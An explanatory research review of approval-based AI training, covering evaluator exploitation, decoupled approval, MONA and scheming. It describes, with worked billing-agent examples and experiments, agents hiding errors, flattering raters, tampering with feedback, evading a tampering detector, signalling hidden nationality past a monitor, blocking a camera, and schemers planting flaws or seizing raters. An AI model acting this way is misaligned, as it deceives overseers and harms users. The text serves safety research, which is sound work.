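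| Policy | True score (50% chance of success, 50% suspicion) | Apparent score | True score (10% chance of success, 90% suspicion) | Apparent score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Skip CUDA | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Try it and log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Try it and hide errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the 50 per cent case, the agent looks best to the human if it hides errors. A logged failure scores −4, while a silent log scores −2 because the human thinks the agent may just have skipped the installation. Hiding errors scores higher than logging them whenever the human's suspicion is below 5/6, or about 83 per cent.

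Greater suspicion removes that incentive but creates another. In the 10 per cent case the agent should skip CUDA, but the log then has no CUDA output, and the human thinks the agent is probably hiding a failure. The policy with the best apparent score therefore attempts an installation that will probably fail, to show that it hid nothing. This is overjustification, and it lowers true value by 3.5 points.

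A human who knew the agent's policy exactly and reasoned perfectly would not make these mistakes, because J_obs would then equal J. Lang and colleagues call that case unrealistic and tried something weaker. They gave the learning algorithm a correct model of what a simulated human could see and believe. In four test cases, ordinary training never found the best policy, while training with this model found it three times, one of which they attribute to luck. It failed in the 50 per cent case above because a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so the algorithm can't infer from the human's choices how much each version is worth.

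### The child who wants a good evaluation

Lang and colleagues' agent chooses from only a handful of policies. Turner argued in 2022 that evaluator errors become far more dangerous when a capable agent can search an enormous number of plans for one that the evaluator will rate highly. He imagines a mother who can choose what her son, who has been misbehaving at school, will care about. He could become "evaluation-child", who cares about doing what his mother would evaluate as working hard and behaving well, or "value-child", who cares about working hard and behaving well.

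Evaluation-child and value-child act alike while their mother is cleverer than they are. Evaluation-child chooses plans by consulting a mental model of her, and as he grows cleverer he finds flaws in how it rates them. She has a crush on the gym teacher, for example, so plans that keep him near the gym teacher get slightly inflated ratings. Much later he discovers that if he writes certain scribbles on a blackboard and tilts his head at 63 degrees, the model returns a rating of ten million instead of the usual eight or nine. The real mother never has to see the blackboard, because he is exploiting the way she would judge the plan. Value-child has no reason to look for such a plan, because he values hard work and scribbling isn't hard work.

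Turner calls the way evaluation-child chooses plans "grader-optimisation". If an agent's final aim is a high evaluation, a plan that gets one through the evaluator's mistake serves that aim as well as a plan that deserves it. The number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length, and Turner expects some to defeat any evaluator people could build. A capable agent has reason to study the evaluator and find such plans. Turner was about 95 per cent confident that developers would not train an evaluator secure against an agent of comparable intelligence, and about 90 per cent confident even if the evaluator were somewhat smarter than the agent.

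This goes beyond the optimiser's curse. Someone who compares three research projects while in a bad mood may reject the best one, but they aren't looking for errors in their own judgement. Turner therefore rejects the common hope that checking a plan is easier than producing one, at least when the agent knows how the checker works and designs the plan to defeat it. He also doubts that capping the rating solves the problem, because many bad plans might reach the cap too.

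Turner extends the criticism to approval-directed agents, but he expects the problem to be "pretty tame" if the set of actions is small. These agents choose among single actions, and there are exponentially fewer of those than long plans. If one action can be three paragraphs of English, however, he expects a smart agent to find seriously misleading ones. The four billing options look like a small set, but "send a polished report" covers every report the agent could write. A truly small set lets people examine each option in advance, but the agent still picks the misleading report if it is one of the four and the rater can't see the bug.

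### Shah's reply

Rohin Shah, another AI alignment researcher, replied to Turner in the comment threads. He accepted that agents can exploit flawed evaluators, but not that developers should therefore prefer value-child. He argued that nearly every promising proposal he knew of uses people as a source of information about what is good, and that errors can enter as any agent learns from them. The mother might get an almost-value-child, who likes challenges that require hard work and enrols in harder and harder courses while his grades collapse. Similarly, if trainers who want an agent to make diamonds mistake a picture of diamonds for real ones and reward the agent for it, they may teach it to want pictures of diamonds.

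Turner replied that values don't have to be perfect. Someone who loses a few of the habits that make up a liking for sweets still likes sweets, whereas a single badly overrated plan can ruin the results of an agent that searches for the highest-rated plan. Shah answered that he was worried about agents learning the wrong values, not values with missing pieces. An agent that has learned to want pretty, transparent rocks will pursue them with all its ability and may fill the universe with quartz.

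He also thought Turner asked too much of evaluators. An evaluator need not be perfect, as long as this particular agent can't exploit its mistakes. It could examine the reasoning behind a plan as well as the plan itself, and reject plans that make the agent much smarter without improving the evaluator to match. Shah also thought evaluators spare people from having to decide in advance exactly what they want, because an unsure evaluator can favour plans that help it find out.

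A commenter who sided with Turner argued that value-child gives developers one problem, instilling the right goal, while evaluation-child gives them two, instilling a goal and building an evaluator that withstands his search. Shah replied that both problems come from the difficulty of judging accurately what a model is doing, and that solving this would make either design workable.

Shah also could not find a definition of grader-optimisation that drew the distinction Turner wanted. Turner had sketched a program for an agent that values diamonds. It generates changes to a plan, predicts how many diamonds each would yield and keeps the improvements. Shah thought this looked like a search for high scores from an internal grader. Turner said the difference lay in the agent's history, because an agent trained to make diamonds would tend to think of plans about diamonds, not of attacks on its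 own diamond-counter. But he admitted that he was still somewhat confused about exactly where to draw the line, and Shah did not agree that approval-directed agents counted as grader-optimisers.

Neither of them disputes that an agent that seeks high evaluations will exploit a serious error in the evaluator if it can find one. They disagree about whether developers can make such errors hard enough to find, and whether instilling the right values directly would be any easier. Shah is right that a trainer's mistakes can corrupt value-child's goals too, but only evaluation-child keeps searching for new mistakes in his mother's judgement after training. An approval-seeking model therefore needs a reliable evaluator for as long as it operates, and a more capable model needs a better evaluator.

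### Approval for each step of thought

Eight years before Turner's argument, Christiano had suggested a way to stop this search. *Approval directed agents* concedes that an agent maximising Hugh's approval might find and take actions that he rates too highly because he doesn't understand them. But Christiano argues that an agent whose internal decisions also follow Hugh's approval won't try to exploit his errors, for the same reason that it wouldn't search for hypnotic sentences. Like value-child, the agent would then have no reason to look for its evaluator's mistakes.

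This answers the part of Turner's argument that depends on a deliberate search, but the optimiser's curse still applies. Suppose Hugh approves of drafting 100 honest-looking reports and sending the one he would rate highest. In the normal-distribution example, half of the winning rating is still error, even though nobody tried to deceive him. Hugh can also misjudge an internal step. He might approve of "make the summary shorter" without noticing that this deletes the only sentence about the bug.

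Small steps should be easier to judge than whole plans, and Turner's exception for small sets of actions supports Christiano here. Mistakes will still occur if the agent takes billions of steps, but they are less likely to combine into an effective deception when no part of the agent is selecting for one. However, Christiano also expects an agent built from approved steps to make some decisions too subtle for Hugh to understand, so Hugh could approve of every step and still be unable to check the result.

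Such an agent is also hard to build. Christiano notes that there is far more data about cause and effect than about what a user approves of, and an internally approval-directed agent needs approval data about its own thinking. He also considers a search that tests candidate agents only on their behaviour. Developers would then have no control over an agent's internal reasoning, and he expects that reasoning would aim at whatever measure of approval the search used. Training a neural network only on ratings of its finished work has a similar weakness, because a report rated 8 gets the same reward whether the model left out the bug by accident or because it worked out that the rater would miss it.

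## Training on approval while removing the motive to tamper

Developers can weaken an agent's motive to tamper, even without knowing what it wants, by changing how approval is used to update its weights. Ordinary reinforcement learning reinforces whatever led to a high rating, including an action that corrupted the rating. DeepMind researchers have proposed two alternatives. In decoupled approval (2020), the agent takes one action but is rated on another, chosen separately, so an action that corrupts the rating is not reinforced by it. In MONA (2025), rewards at later steps do not reinforce the earlier steps that led to them.

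### Rating an action the agent may not have taken

An agent trained on approval usually acts first, and the supervisor then rates the action. If the action corrupts its own rating, the training algorithm never receives an uncorrupted one. One remedy is for the agent to describe each action and wait for a score before acting. The supervisor would then score the action before it could affect the rating, but a person would have to be available at every step. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) offers a substitute that lets the supervisor rate actions at any time.

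In state s, the policy π assigns a probability to each available action. The algorithm draws two actions from π independently. The agent executes the first, a, and the supervisor rates the second, k, which is called the query. The supervisor's true rating is δ(s, k), but the executed action may have corrupted it by the time it arrives. The algorithm then changes the weights θ as follows:

θ ← θ + α · d · ∇ log π(k | s)

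Here d is the rating as received, α sets the size of the change, and the last term is the direction that makes k more likely. A high rating therefore reinforces the query, not the executed action. Setting k equal to a would give the ordinary method.

The proof assumes that corruption adds some amount c, which may depend on the state s′ that the executed action leads to but not on the query, so that d = δ(s, k) + c(s′). Because the two draws are independent, the average update splits into two parts:

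E[δ(s, k) ∇ log π(k | s)] + E[c(s′)] · E[∇ log π(k | s)]

The final factor is always zero because probabilities must sum to one, so any increase in the probability of some actions is offset by an equal decrease in others. The corruption therefore doesn't affect the average update, which is the same as it would be with honest ratings.

The billing agent example shows how much depends on the assumption. Suppose the uninfluenced rater rates the honest fix 6 and any tampering 0, and let p be the probability that the agent executes the tampering action. The table gives the average rating received for each query.

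| Effect of the tampering action | Query: honest fix | Query: tampering |
|---|---:|---:|
| Adds 10 to every rating | 6 + 10p | 10p |
| Replaces every rating with 10 | 6 + 4p | 10p |
| Flatters the rater, who then gives the fix 2 and flattery 9 | 6 − 4p | 9p |

Under ordinary training, tampering would earn 9 or 10 in all three cases and beat the honest fix. Under decoupled approval, the honest fix keeps its full lead of 6 in the top row. Overwriting every rating breaks the assumption but only shrinks the lead, to 6 − 6p. Flattery is worse because it specifically raises the rating of flattery. In the bottom row, the billing agent faces the same comparison as Christiano's agent Arthur, so training reinforces flattery once the agent flatters more than about 46 per cent of the time. Uesato and colleagues call such actions "self-aggrandizing" and think the assumption is too strong for many real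 settings. They suggest, but haven't proved, that a guarantee might still hold if the agent rarely takes such actions, which is consistent with the bottom row.

### Tampering in REALab

To test the method, the team needed a simulation in which an agent could tamper with its own feedback. In most simulations, the agent's actions can't affect the channel that delivers reward. In *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a simulated 3D world, the distance between two blocks stores each rating, and the agent can push or throw the blocks. Moving one block corrupts the next reading, while moving the other corrupts every later reading. The blocks stand in for a human user's feedback. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a personal assistant that gets its user hooked on games, which makes the user's preferences easier to predict and satisfy.

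In the main task, the agent collected apples. Small ones were worth 1 point, and a large one behind a door was worth 10 but ended the episode. Approval came from a network that had learned the task with secure rewards and did not penalise tampering. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the true and received feedback ever differed by more than 10.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
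|---|---:|---:|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the executed action (policy gradient) | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval (policy gradient) | 6% | 13.7 |
| Secure rewards, for comparison | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came before decoupling, because both approval agents learned only from the rating of a single action, with no credit for later ratings. Neither gained by making a detour to the blocks. The agent without decoupling threw a block when it came across one on its way to the apples, then went back to collecting apples. Decoupling reduced tampering to the rate of the agent with secure rewards, which had nothing to gain from moving the blocks. A second pair of agents used Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action. They tampered in 26 per cent of episodes without decoupling and 12 per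 cent with it. Each approval result averages only two training runs, but the runs differed by less than 3 percentage points.

Penalising tampering directly can teach an agent to evade detection. The detector flagged 98 per cent of episodes from a tampering agent that it had not seen in training. But a new agent trained against the detector learned to shift both blocks a little at a time, and it tampered undetected in 46 per cent of episodes.

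Decoupled approval is also harder for the supervisor, who has to judge actions whose results may never occur. Uesato and colleagues assume these judgements are accurate. In the experiment, a network supplied the judgements over roughly 100 million steps, far more than people could rate.

More recently, *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) applied a looser form of decoupling to language models. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B graded their own work on three tasks. When the grades determined the reward, the models inflated them without becoming more accurate, especially on ambiguous tasks such as summarisation. Removing the grades from the reward reduced the inflation but left significant overconfidence. Africa and Ting caution that a model aware of its situation might still inflate its grades for other reasons, such as influencing whether developers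 deploy it.

### How MONA works

Decoupled approval deals with actions that corrupt feedback immediately, but an agent that plans further ahead could use early steps to set up a high rating later. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA* ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), call this multi-step reward hacking, which is an undesired strategy that earns a high return and needs at least two steps, none of which is enough alone.

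An ordinary agent at step i maximises its whole expected return, including the rewards at later steps. A MONA agent maximises only

r_I(s_i, a) + r_A(s_i, a)

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. The agent can still learn long plans, because r_A rewards steps whose benefits come later. But the overseer has to see those benefits in advance. The forecast may draw on the agent's explanation of its action or on months of human research, but not on what the action turned out to cause.

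Suppose the billing agent must set up an error log before it writes its report. The overseer scores a full log 5 and a thin log 4. The report scores 6 if the rater can check it against a full log and 9 if the log is thin. Ordinary training adds the two scores, so it reinforces the thin log, which totals 13, over the full log, which totals 11. MONA uses only the log's own score at the first step, so it reinforces the full log, even if nobody suspects that a thin log could hide anything.

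Farquhar and colleagues state this as Theorem 3.1. When a MONA agent chooses action a_i, it has an incentive to control the state s_i that the action immediately affects and the two rewards at that step, but not the later states s_(i+1), …, s_T or the later rewards. An ordinary agent has an incentive to control all of these. The proof uses a diagram with arrows showing which variables affect which. An agent has an incentive to control a variable if a path of arrows runs from its action through that variable to something it is maximising. The MONA agent does not maximise later rewards, so no such path runs through the later states.

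The agent can still influence the current approval, so it still has a motive to make the overseer think well of its present action. If a flattering message takes only one step, MONA reinforces it just as ordinary training does. Developers are supposed to limit the damage by making each step small enough to judge accurately. That becomes harder as agents grow more capable, because they can do more in one step.

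### Three experiments

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in all three experiments. The two language-model tests had two steps each and gave both methods the same rewards. The methods differed only in whether the second step's reward also reinforced the first step.

In the first test, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model from 2024, wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another copy of the model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The reward for the code depended mainly on the share of the model's own tests it passed. The experiment used 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation, with ten training runs for each method.

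Ordinary training taught the model to write easy tests. When asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using an already sorted list, and a program that returned the list unchanged. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on separate, thorough tests. The MONA model earned less measured reward but did better on the thorough tests. For the same problem, it called Python's sorting function. The result is less natural because the researchers told Gemini, which already wrote good code, to act as a bad programmer so that it had room to improve. They believe this instruction affected what the model explored during training.

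In the second test, which dealt with hidden reasoning, the model summarised a loan application, leaving out the applicant's nationality, and then accepted or rejected the loan from the summary alone. A monitor penalised any hint of nationality in the summary. The researchers built the data so that cash flow predicted the rewarded decision 70 per cent of the time and nationality predicted it every time. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

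The MONA model scored about 0.4, well below the ordinarily trained model. The monitor gave neither model more than a negligible penalty. When the researchers switched only the nationality in the applications, the ordinary model's performance fell sharply and the MONA model's did not. The ordinary model had learned to signal nationality through the tone of its summaries. It described a Welsh applicant, whom the data favoured, as having a very low debt-to-income ratio, but wrote of an otherwise identical English applicant that expenses left very little disposable income. Each summary looks reasonable by itself, so a monitor that reads them one at a time would find little to flag.

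The third test, Camera Dropbox, allowed longer plans in a much simpler world. An agent on a 4 × 4 grid earns 1 point for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 per step. The episode ends if a camera detects a box going in, so the intended behaviour is to deliver one box. An agent that first pushes a box in front of the camera can deliver both. The researchers varied how many steps ahead the agent optimised, from one (MONA) to the full 50. With accurate approval, the one-step agent delivered a single box, and agents that looked further ahead learned to block the camera. Adding random errors to the approval meant the agent had to look further ahead to complete the task at all. Even with large errors, at some horizon the agent performed well without blocking the camera.

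The team also ran this test with a neural network. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, calculated from the released data that ordinary training ended with the agent cheating 91.5 per cent of the time and doing the intended task 7.7 per cent. With MONA, the agent cheated 0 per cent of the time and did the intended task 99.9 per cent. The calculation confirms the published contrast but isn't an independent replication, since Heath did not repeat the full training.

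These environments were built to make cheating easy to produce and to see. In another environment, two language-model agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. Farquhar and colleagues expected ordinary training to teach the agents to collude, but they tried collusion without ever settling on it, so there was no learned collusion for MONA to prevent.

### When approval depends on results

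A developer might want to improve the overseer's forecasts by checking how things turn out. The researchers tried this in the loan test. They had a frozen copy of the model make the loan decision from each summary, and used the resulting reward as approval for the summary. The model being trained gained nothing from its own later decision, but it again learned to convey nationality through tone, because the frozen copy responded to the tone. In the billing example, a forecast based on the report's eventual score would bring the 9 back into the first step's comparison, and the thin log would win.

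Farquhar and colleagues describe several ways to construct approval, which become less safe as they depend more on results. An overseer can ask whether an action would help them finish the task themselves, which is very safe but rules out any plan they couldn't carry out. An overseer who instead predicts how useful the action will be to the agent allows more plans, and the main loan and programming tests used this kind of approval. In the least safe version, the overseer waits for the real outcome and rewards the action accordingly, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

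Forecasts can bring the problem back even when nobody observes the outcome. Suppose the overseer of the loan model consults a prediction market, in which traders bet on how well each summary will do. The traders may notice the hidden signal and correctly predict a high reward. The overseer then approves of the summary without knowing why it will succeed. Forecasts protect against hidden strategies only if the overseer understands why the action is good.

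### The cost in capability

For the same reason, MONA discourages good plans that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players took it for a blunder and only later recognised it as brilliant. An overseer forecasting its value would probably have rated it poorly, so MONA would have discouraged it. That would be a pure loss in Go, where the reward is for winning and the designers want the program to win. In the programming test, however, the measured reward was flawed, and giving up some of it produced better code.

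In theory the loss can be small. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds the best possible policy if r_A equals the future reward a perfect agent would collect. If r_A equals the future reward a human expert would collect, MONA does at least as well as the expert. It can do better, by an amount that depends on the forecasts. Farquhar said in the talk *Optimization around Control* that this kind of training removes planning for the future, and developers have to restore that foresight another way.

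Heath tried this with learned approval, using two simple classifiers instead of perfect forecasts. The classifiers estimated how likely each action was to belong to intended behaviour or to cheating, and the reward was the difference between the two estimates. The best run showed no cheating, but the agent did the intended task only 11.9 per cent of the time. The absence of cheating is weak evidence of safety, because an agent that has barely learned to move boxes can't use one to block a camera. Heath's runs lasted at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most configurations were run only once. With longer training, the agent might have learned to do the task or to cheat.

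Farquhar and colleagues proposed MONA for systems whose strategies people can no longer evaluate. They did not recommend it for the systems of 2025, which they thought developers could still monitor and correct. When people cannot evaluate a system's strategies, they are also most likely to miss a good plan when forecasting.

### What the model brings to training

Both methods change what training reinforces, but neither shows what goal the trained model has learned. Uesato and colleagues define incentives by the direction of the weight updates and the policy they converge to, which are properties of the algorithm. Theorem 3.1 describes an agent that maximises the MONA objective. A trained network may have learned a different goal, such as being well regarded next year, and would then have a reason to act at an early step to improve its later standing. MONA would give it no extra reward for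 doing so. But if the network waited for an opportunity that never arose in training, the updates would have no such behaviour to discourage.

MONA can remove bad behaviour that appears in training. In Camera Dropbox, Farquhar and colleagues started one agent with a policy of always blocking the camera. Under MONA, it switched to delivering one box in about as many training steps as an agent learning from scratch. They acknowledge that a model may also pursue reward hacks that its reinforcement learning did not encourage, for instance because of a character its developers gave it. MONA also does not guarantee against hacks found by accident. If the overseer preferred the thin log because it was easier to read, MONA would reinforce that choice, and the agent could exploit the thin log at the next step.

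In one run of the loan experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's score, so the model was rewarded for mentioning nationality. The ordinarily trained model still didn't mention it and instead conveyed it through tone. The researchers think the model was already disinclined to mention nationality before this training, so it rarely did what the reversed score would have reinforced.

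## Approval at the end of the episode and approval that lasts

A model that wants approval only at the end of the episode can ignore whatever its evaluator finds out afterwards, but one that wants lasting approval has to plan for those discoveries. Suppose the billing rater reviews the work again after a month, when customers have had time to complain. The figures are again illustrative.

| Option | Verdict at the end of the episode | Verdict a month later |
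|---|---:|---:|
| A. Honest partial fix | 6 | 7 |
| B. Polished report that hides a bug | 8 | 2 |
| C. Message that flatters and pressures the rater | 9 | 3 |
| D. Overwriting the score file | 1 | 0 |

The honest fix gains a point because everything the agent reported has turned out to be true. The polished report loses six points when customers run into the bug, and the effect of the flattery mostly wears off. A model whose goal is approval at the end of the episode still sends the flattering message, while one whose goal is approval a month later makes the honest fix.

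Suppose the agent also has an option E, which hides the bug and filters out customers' complaints about wrong charges so that the rater never sees them. The rater gives this 8 at the end of the episode and 9 a month later, because a month without complaints seems to confirm the report. The model whose goal is lasting approval now chooses E, since 9 beats 7. The model whose goal is approval at the end of the episode still sends the flattering message, because the filter doesn't raise its rating by then. If a model can control the scrutiny its work receives, the goal of lasting approval therefore no longer favours work that would survive scrutiny.

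The choice between A and E depends on how reliable that control is. If the rater gives 0 on discovering the filter, E's expected verdict is 9 times the chance that the filter holds. This exceeds A's 7 only when that chance is above 7/9, or about 78 per cent. If the truth can reach the rater by several independent routes, such as complaints, bank records and an outside audit, the agent might be able to block each one with 95 per cent probability. With four routes, E's expected verdict is about 7.3, so the agent hides the bug. With five, it falls to about 6.96, slightly below the verdict for the honest fix. If the agent could block each route with 99 per cent probability, it would take 26 routes to make the honest fix score higher.

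The same applies to time if the agent has to keep hiding the bug month after month. With a 95 per cent chance of success each month, hiding the bug is the better choice if the verdict that matters is four months away, but not if it is five months away. A longer horizon therefore favours honesty as long as the agent could still lose control. If the agent can make its control permanent, waiting adds no further risk, and a longer horizon only gives it more time to build that control.

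### Late scores and edited scores

Whether the later verdict falls outside the episode depends on how developers train the agent. If they wait a month before scoring the billing work, the month is part of the episode, and training directly reinforces E whenever the agent tries it and succeeds. Developers have good reason to wait, because a later score reflects more of the work's consequences. They might also score the work at once and correct the score later, but Carlsmith warns that such corrections can accidentally extend the episode. A model might come to care that nobody ever edits a certain number in a database, which would give it a reason to gain power and keep it indefinitely.

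Scoring a model quickly doesn't guarantee that it learns a short-term goal either. In *Two concepts of an "episode"*, part of the same 2023 report, Carlsmith imagines training a model to collect gold coins within ten minutes. The model could learn to want as many coins as possible over all time, and this goal might earn just as much reward in those ten minutes.

### Playing along now for approval later

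In training, the honest fix scores 6 and flattery scores 9, so training tends to change a model that seeks lasting approval if it keeps choosing the honest fix. If the model understands this, it may flatter the rater for now, even though the rater will think less of the work in a month, and wait until the company gives it access to the complaints system. That would make it a schemer in Carlsmith's sense, because it would be performing well now in order to gain power later.

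A model that wants lasting approval but simply makes the honest fix is not scheming. Carlsmith allows that some models with long-term goals won't play along in training, perhaps because it isn't a good strategy for them, and expects such models to show their aims fairly openly.

The distinction affects what developers have to guard against. Suppose no AI could seize control of the reward process within the next six months. On Carlsmith's account, a model whose episodes are shorter than that has no reason to prepare for a takeover of the process, and would report other AIs' preparations if doing so earned it more reward. A schemer might help with the preparations, keep quiet about a security flaw that it could use later, or plant one in the company's code. Carlsmith compares software written to impress a naive supervisor, even if it has bugs, with software written to embezzle money without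 the supervisor noticing. Option B resembles the first and option E the second.

A schemer usually loses some immediate reward through this kind of sabotage, and fear of discovery might keep it from trying anything while people are still in control. But a schemer may also be harder to correct. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* (2026), from the team behind Højmark and colleagues' experiments, asks whether reward-seeking makes models resist correction through further training. According to the paper, the case for expecting this is strongest for models that please their overseers now to accomplish something else later.

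### Seizing the raters within one episode

A reader of Carlsmith's report objected that the long-term goal is basically unnecessary, because a model that wants high ratings for a single episode already has a motive to seize its raters. The reader imagined an AI that could put its raters into suits that only let them signal "thumbs up". Suppose training includes simulations in which the AI gets this opportunity. The AI knows how its training works, so it reasons that the simulated people won't be the ones rating it. The real raters would see what it did and mark it down, so it leaves the simulated people alone, and training reinforces that reasoning. Once the AI is deployed, the same reasoning leads it to use the suits, because the people it can put into them are now its actual raters. It never plans beyond the episode or sets out to deceive anyone.

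Carlsmith agreed that such a model has a dangerous incentive to seize control of the reward process and will sometimes fake good behaviour as a result. He still considered schemers substantially more frightening, especially when episodes are too short for the model to take control. A short-term goal can therefore give a model the motive to seize control, but its opportunity depends largely on how long it thinks its episode is. Redwood Research points out that an AI that gets its reward after building one training environment is unlikely to be able to disempower humanity before then. If it regards its whole deployment as a single episode, it has far more time.

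The suits also work better for getting ratings than for getting approval. They force raters to give the rating without changing what they think, so a model that wants its raters to judge it favourably gains nothing from the suits. It would need to persuade, drug or mislead the raters, which may be harder, though it can be as simple as sending a message, as in option C.

Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) warns that models with modest short-term goals are often easy to satisfy, so other AIs or people who want power could recruit them with a suitable reward. Redwood Research also doubts that short-term goals would survive much reflection. If a model is mostly motivated by immediate reward but cares slightly about the distant future, only its long-term motive gives it a reason to shape its later goals.

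### Never noticing anything to fix

Redwood Research describes a related goal, which it credits to AI researcher Sam Marks. A model with this goal wants above all for things to look good to its developers, and for them never to notice anything that would make them want to fix it. It would probably also have other drives that make it useful. Redwood Research calls this goal highly natural and expects it could produce misalignment that is hard to notice even though the model isn't scheming.

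Such a model needs to avoid one particular unfavourable judgement permanently, and it can do that without anyone admiring its work. It therefore has more reason not to confess a mistake than a model that wants lasting approval does. Suppose the billing agent finds that it introduced the bug itself through a careless habit. A rater might think better of the agent for admitting this, as the rise from 6 to 7 for the honest fix suggests. But the admission would also tell the developers that the agent has a habit worth correcting, which is the judgement this model aims to avoid. It could meet its goal by having no faults, but when it does have one, it can meet the goal only by concealing it.

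### Offering the model what it wants

Developers could try to tell short-term goals from lasting ones with an "honest test". In Redwood Research's description, developers give the AI full control over its own weights and training process inside an isolated container, tell it truthfully what they have done, and see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. A model that cares only about the current episode should do so even if it knows that developers will then refuse to deploy it. Carlsmith contrasts this with a trap, which tricks a model into thinking it has a chance to escape. A capable model may recognise a trap, but an honest test gives the model a reason to reveal its goal.

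The offer to an approval-seeking model has to be approval. Developers could tell the billing agent that today's rater will give 10 to a report that hides the bug, and that a second team will later read everything and decide whether to keep the model. An agent that wants a high rating at the end of the episode accepts, because flattery would get it only a 9. An agent that wants lasting approval refuses, but so does one that wants the program to work, so a refusal doesn't show that the model's goals are good.

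A model may also refuse an offer because it doesn't believe it. Redwood Research asks how the AI would know that developers won't interrupt it as soon as it misbehaves and train it not to do so again. If a false offer would earn the billing agent 0, it accepts only when it is more than 90 per cent sure that the offer is real. If the usual rater detected both flattery and hidden bugs, the agent's best alternative would be the 6 for the honest fix, and it would accept when more than 60 per cent sure. Developers therefore learn more from the test when the model has little to lose by accepting.

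Developers could build a reputation for honesty or train the model to trust them, although Redwood Research thinks neither may work. Carlsmith adds that trust is harder to win if developers have deceived the model elsewhere, for example with traps. Training a model to stop accepting such offers could make matters worse, because it may learn only to disbelieve them. Even if a model accepts an offer, this gives limited reassurance, because a model with a slight interest in long-term power would still accept if the immediate gain outweighed that interest. The same interest could be enough to make it plant a security flaw when it has almost nothing to lose by doing so.

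### Whose later verdict counts

Option E controls the facts without changing the rater's standards. An agent can also secure later approval by changing what people want, which makes it unclear whether the later verdict should count. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. The assistant has learned through training to maximise her future satisfaction, and that soothing her health worries achieves this better than encouraging good habits. Alice ends up eating badly and is truly satisfied, although she might have been horrified by this outcome when she made the request.

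Let R_θ(t) be the value that a person in state of mind θ gives to what happens at step t. The state of mind, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions, starts as θ_0, is θ_t at step t and ends as θ_H. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to add up these values, including:

- initial reward: Σ R_θ_0(t), which judges every step by the person's original standards
- real-time reward: Σ R_θ_t(t), which judges each step by the standards of that moment
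- final reward: Σ R_θ_H(t), which judges every step by the standards the person ends up with

The present-verdict rule is close to the first of these sums, and a wish for lasting approval is close to the last.

In another example, an AI can expose Bob to conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob initially rates the exposure at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates further exposure at +100. Under real-time reward, the total for converting Bob becomes positive at the third step, when it is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. Under final reward, it is positive from the first step, because the converted Bob also rates his own conversion. Carroll and colleagues call the final-reward objective "carte blanche" for influence. They consider it similar to standard training on human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers after reading them. A rating at the end of a conversation therefore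 comes from someone the conversation may already have changed.

Initial reward protects Bob if he starts out uninterested in conspiracies. If he is already a conspiracy theorist, it leads the AI to keep him one and to pull him back if he loses interest. Initial reward can also make people miserable. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, so the AI pushes him to become one and keeps encouraging him after he has come to hate the life.

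Two of the other objectives try to separate good influence from bad. One uses the standards a person would have developed without the AI. The billing agent would then gain nothing from corrupting the rater's standards, but also nothing from teaching the rater how the company's discounts work. The other allows an action only if every version of the person that the AI could bring about prefers the result to the AI doing nothing. Bob's two selves disagree completely, so this rule would not let the AI act. Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either permit some undesirable influence or are impractically cautious.

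They also find that looking further ahead can help or harm, as with option E. A recommender system that plans one step ahead chooses clickbait, because clickbait attracts clicks now and loses the user's trust only later. A longer horizon lets the system account for that loss. A longer horizon is worse for Bob, because it gives the AI time to make up for what it initially loses by converting him.

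### Ratings that wait for the consequences

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested whether later ratings teach a model to be honest. They argue that someone who rates advice immediately is rating a prediction of the outcome, which the adviser can inflate. In their method, called hindsight simulation, a language model simulates the user's decision and its consequences, and the evaluator sees the result before rating the advice. The simulator can work out the consequences without seeing the adviser's claims, so a false claim may change what the user buys but not how good the product is.

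In the main experiment, a chatbot advised shoppers who could buy one of three products or nothing. The chatbot could see a table of prices and features that the shoppers couldn't. Llama-3.1-70B played the shopper, the evaluator and the simulator. A purchase that didn't meet the shopper's requirement had a true utility of −1, and buying nothing had a utility of 0. A suitable purchase scored up to 1, depending on how close its price was to that of the cheapest suitable option.

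After training on immediate ratings, the chatbot Llama-2-7B earned an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but the shoppers' true utility averaged −0.71. It falsely told shoppers who needed an 8K television that products had this resolution. Training on ratings given after the simulated outcome lowered the average rating to 0.41 but raised true utility to 0.18. The simulator didn't have to be very good, since true utility still reached 0.12 when the chatbot's own, much smaller model simulated the outcomes.

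Liang and colleagues then had 200 people use chatbots based on Llama-3-8B. Each person rated the service after deciding whether to buy a product, and again after learning whether any product they bought met their requirement. Buyers could then keep or return the product, and the researchers used these choices to calculate the regret rate.

| Chatbot's training | First rating (1–5) | Second rating (1–5) | True utility | Regret rate |
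|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Ratings after simulated outcomes | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

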